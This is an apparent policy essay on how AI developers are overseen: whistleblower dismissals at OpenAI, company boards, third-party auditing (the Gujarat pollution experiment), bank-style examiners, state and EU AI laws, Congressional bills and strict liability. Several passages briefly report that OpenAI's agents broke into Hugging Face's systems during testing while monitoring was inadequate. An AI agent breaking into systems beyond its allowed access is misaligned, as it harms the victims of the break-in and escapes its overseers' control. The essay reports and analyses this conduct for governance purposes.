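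Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relays reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation. If those chats concerned company business, OpenAI had a reasonable complaint, because prosecutors expect companies to keep such records. But using disappearing messages doesn't show that anyone shared a secret, and the researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

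The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right, and both could be partly true. OpenAI might have objected to how Korbak spoke to METR but not to the safety concerns he raised. A fair test would be whether the rules were clear beforehand and whether OpenAI punished similar breaches by employees who hadn't raised concerns. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing the relevant policies during the investigation.

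Under the guidance, prosecutors also consider whether employees learn the actual reasons for discipline and whether a company has given false ones to avoid scrutiny, while recognising that there can be legal reasons to keep details private. OpenAI could protect its staff's privacy and still let an independent reviewer examine the evidence. Without such a review, employees who work with outside auditors may reasonably fear for their jobs, even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals.

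The letter from Congress also contains an allegation more clearly tied to commercial pressure. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that is accurate, people who could have acted on the warning put the release schedule first. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

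### What the boards can block

The dismissed researchers addressed their letter partly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Under terms Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures and stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

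That is stronger than a right to give advice. But when OpenAI adopted the structure, all of the foundation's directors except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company were supervising their own decisions. The committee's stated powers concern models and safety practices, so it might review how OpenAI enforces its usage policy, but it may never see a decision to keep one large customer.

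A board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive can be difficult to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale, though they may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly.

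Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees can appoint and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees can't stop a model's release or ban a customer themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them, which could take too long if a launch were a week away.

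A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who use their power badly, but it also lets investors weaken the Trust if its decisions become too expensive. The trustees own no shares, which removes one conflict of interest, but they still depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when revenue is affecting enforcement.

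## Which outside checks catch what a company does not report?

An outside checker must be able to find out what a company would rather keep to itself, and to report it without being worse off for doing so. Auditors often stand to lose by reporting problems, because the company they check is also their customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

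### When the factory picks its own auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

As safeguards, the system required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certificates for a false report. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

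In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator at 473 factories over two years. About half the factories kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

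The team also sent engineers to a sample of factories under the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for smoke particles from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

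Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the new scheme.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for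 factories far over the limit, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

The experiment tested its changes together, so it can't show which one had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

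American AI policy is moving closer to Gujarat's old system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account, says developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies".

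A ban on contingent payment wouldn't have fixed Gujarat's problem, because an auditor who knows the factory can hire somebody else next year has a reason to write a clean report even without a promised bonus. A regulator could instead charge each AI developer a fee and choose the evaluator itself. That would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because far fewer organisations can test a frontier model.

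### Who exposes misconduct

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that exposing fraud takes a wide range of people, including many who don't do it as part of their job. According to their 2007 working paper, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, and auditors and the media 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, revealed 6%.

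These shares cover only exposed frauds. The three economists later used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. More frauds came to light at these companies than at others, and the economists inferred that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. This fits the Gujarat result, since an auditor with no past reports to defend is also freer to report what it finds.

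People outside the formal system of checks exposed most of the companies in this history. A "frustrated staff member" gave Reuters the Meta documents, according to Wiblin. University researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions on the road, and an arrested fugitive told investigators how to buy illegal drug adverts from Google.

Employees know the most but often suffer badly for speaking up. Business Ethics (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was employees who could sue on the government's behalf under an American law on fraud against public funds, because they receive part of any money recovered. The 2007 paper found that these rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. But this was not an experiment, and companies that sell to the government differ from others in many ways, so the rewards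 may not fully explain the difference.

The United States has since extended rewards to people who report other crimes. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, and a similar scheme covers money laundering. But a reviewer at an AI developer who saw a large customer break the usage policy would usually get nothing, because the rewards cover violations of certain laws, not a company's own rules. The reviewer might qualify if the company had also misled its investors.

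California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees from punishment for reporting dangers but offers them no financial reward for doing so. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection mainly covers staff who assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents, so someone who reviews accounts for ordinary fraud might not have it.

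### Independent monitors

An independent monitor enters a company after a scandal, with access that ordinary auditors rarely get. Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement required a monitor. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, examined the company for three years and certified its compliance programme in September 2020.

It is hard to tell how much Volkswagen's monitor achieved. The company was also paying billions of dollars, losing senior managers to prosecution and trying to win back customers, so it might have reformed without him. Researchers cannot randomly assign monitors to guilty companies to measure their effect.

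MoneyGram's 2012 settlement included a monitor, yet prosecutors later found serious weaknesses in the company's anti-fraud system. A monitor can recommend changes and report when the company refuses to make them, but its managers still have to pay for them and drop the profitable agents.

The public also learns little from most monitorships. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to release the monitor's report on HSBC, a British bank that had admitted failures in its money-laundering controls. TD Bank's monitors report to the Department of Justice and FinCEN, so the public learns about the bank's progress mostly from what TD tells investors. Secrecy may encourage employees to speak openly to the monitor, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the monitor is doing a good job.

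American prosecutors usually choose a monitor from several candidates the company proposes, and the company pays the monitor. This is safer than Gujarat's old system because the company can't dismiss a monitor for an unwelcome finding. But a lawyer who hopes other companies will nominate them in the future still has some reason to avoid a reputation for harshness.

### Examiners inside the company

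Government examiners work full time inside large American banks, where they read internal risk assessments, watch how managers make decisions and raise concerns before anything collapses. Wiblin argues that AI developers need something similar, partly because the technology changes so quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser who is generally sceptical of heavy regulation, told him that bank supervision was quite similar to what AI might eventually need.

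Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that rules for frontier AI should apply to the company as a whole instead of to each model it releases. Much of the evidence that safety rules are eroding is about the company, such as its review budget or how often sales staff get their way, and testing the finished model can't reveal it.

An examiner could find some of this with very little work. Suppose managers overrule the enforcement team in 5% of cases involving large customers. An examiner who checks 60 large-customer cases at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one overruled decision. If the company chooses the 60 cases, it can leave out all the overruled ones. An examiner could also recalculate the violating revenue share or monitoring coverage from the company's raw records.

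*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and others, describes a lighter approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. This uses the developers' expertise, but verification is the harder part, and California still has to strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations, according to the report.

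The record of bank supervision is a serious objection to this idea. Wiblin concedes that examiners were inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In 2009 he reported that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were often afraid to speak up.

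Later cases had similar problems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had examiners at Wells Fargo throughout the bank's sales scandal. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC said its staff had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives, but had not properly investigated the cause. The OCC also supervised TD Bank throughout the decade in which the bank failed to add monitoring, and had identified the missing procedure in 2013.

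At both banks the OCC had important information and was slow to act on it. Automatic consequences might have solved that problem, but more access would not have. The OCC's 2024 order against TD allows the agency to shrink the bank if reforms are late, and an AI regulator could similarly limit a developer's new contracts if a serious finding stayed open for more than a year.

Examiners can also come to see a company's problems as its managers do. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. An examiner depends on the company's staff for explanations, sees them every day and may want a job there. The risk is probably greater in AI because so few people have the expertise. *Trust but Verify* notes that one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and that Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Another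 author went to work for the California government. These moves don't imply anything improper, but a regulator would be recruiting from the same small group as the companies. Rotating examiners regularly would help, and so would having a separate team repeat a random sample of their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Examiners at an AI developer might see private conversations, unreleased models and how its filters catch attackers. A leak could endanger customers or help a hostile government. The company could reduce the risk of a leak by letting examiners work only on its own systems and hiding users' names, but it would then control part of what they saw.

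American law generally forbids banks to publish what their examiners tell them, so TD's investors couldn't read the OCC's criticisms. Under similar secrecy, a supervised AI developer could reassure the public that government experts were on site while those experts were privately alarmed. Publishing a few figures each year, such as how many serious findings remained open and for how long, would reduce that risk without exposing any customer or model.

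### Laws that hold a developer to its own rules

Until such supervision exists, outsiders depend on laws that penalise a developer for breaking or misdescribing its published rules. This table covers the main ones.

| Law | Does it reach usage policies? | Does it reach safety frameworks? | Maximum penalty | Has it been enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on deceptive practices | Yes, if the company misleads consumers about its rules or enforcement | Yes, on the same basis | Usually none for a first violation, then over $50,000 per breach of an order | Yes against other companies, but apparently not against an AI developer for neglecting its usage policy |
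| California's SB 53 | Only a duty to publish restrictions on use | Yes | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Only a duty to document them | Yes, for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine, and the power to impose one began in August 2026 |

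Deception law comes closest to covering a usage policy that nobody enforces. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company's claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In September 2025, the operator of Pornhub settled allegations by the FTC and Utah that it had claimed to forbid child abuse material and videos made without consent while doing little to remove them. An AI developer that advertised a strict ban on fraud and knowingly kept fraudulent customers would be in a similar position.

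States have their own deception laws, and some carry much larger penalties, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. But a policy that says customers "may not" commit fraud isn't clearly a promise that the company will look for fraud.

SB 53 goes further for safety frameworks by penalising a large developer that breaks its own framework and also forbidding materially false statements about compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the penalty of $1 million per violation is small, equal to about 26 minutes of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

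The law also has gaps. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

California's attorney general has pursued OpenAI anyway. He opened a formal investigation into the break-in in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these claims. If Pho is right about SB 53, the case probably depends mainly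 on older, more general laws. It concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not how it treats customers who break its usage policy.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That could make it easier for New York to adopt bank-style supervision. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law based on safety frameworks and incident reports.

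The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, partly by writing a safety framework and following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter and Meta refused, but the Act applies to all of them. The European Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to test a model. SB 53 doesn't give California these powers.

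None of the three AI laws requires a developer to enforce its usage policy. The EU's Digital Services Act does require online services to apply their published restrictions diligently and fairly. But it was written mainly for services that host or pass on other people's content, and it covers only some features of an AI product.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills in Congress, none of which has become law, would create a federal regulator for frontier AI inside the Commerce Department. All three would have outsiders evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

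The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a company's models become more capable.

Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, says the bill includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections. Jacobs said that now "the companies write their own rules". The emergency power to stop a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem.

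Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing, so the Gujarat question of who chooses and pays the tester matters more for them than for the SAFE AI Act. Government evaluators don't need a developer's business, although they can still be captured.

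In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had written to the Senate asking it to preserve those laws, require independent audits, and have the government set standards instead of the companies.

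Anthropic's draft would give the government less power, letting it block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that the draft looks like a victory for Anthropic's business interests. Such a high threshold would do nothing about the gradual erosion of a company's safety rules. It would protect developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons, which Anthropic has some cause to worry about given its dispute with the Pentagon.

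The three bills have a similar gap. Hashim and colleagues describe them as focused on whether a model is safe to release, but a model could pass every test while its developer let a large reseller's customers use it for fraud. Evaluators working inside the company would be well placed to notice this, but only if the law required them to examine enforcement records as well as models.

### Liability without proof of fault

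Another approach is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Normally a victim has to prove that a company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company is responsible even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the tiger causes, however good the cage was.

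This could matter for erosion because evidence of carelessness is usually inside the company. Suppose a better monitoring system would cost a developer $40 million and prevent $100 million of harm to other people. If victims can prove negligence only a quarter of the time, the system would save the developer an expected $25 million in compensation, which is less than it costs. If strict liability lets victims win three-quarters of the time, the expected saving rises to $75 million and the system is worth buying.

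But if only one victim in five can trace the harm to the developer's model, the expected saving under strict liability falls to $15 million, and the developer again has no financial reason to act. Strict liability would therefore work better for an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers and leaves records than for a fraudulent email that a model helped to write.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits that distinction. It would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the rule wouldn't obviously cover a customer who deliberately used a model to defraud people, which is the kind of harm usage policies are mostly meant to prevent.

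Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage companies from releasing open models, and might push AI developers into their customers' businesses. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it might be unable to bear unlimited liability for it. And a developer that had to pay for mistakes in other companies' products might prefer to build those products itself. A very large disaster could also cost more than the developer owns, so the threat of paying would deter it less. Lawmakers could require insurance to cover part of that gap, and an insurer would have its own reason to ask how many reviewers the developer employs.
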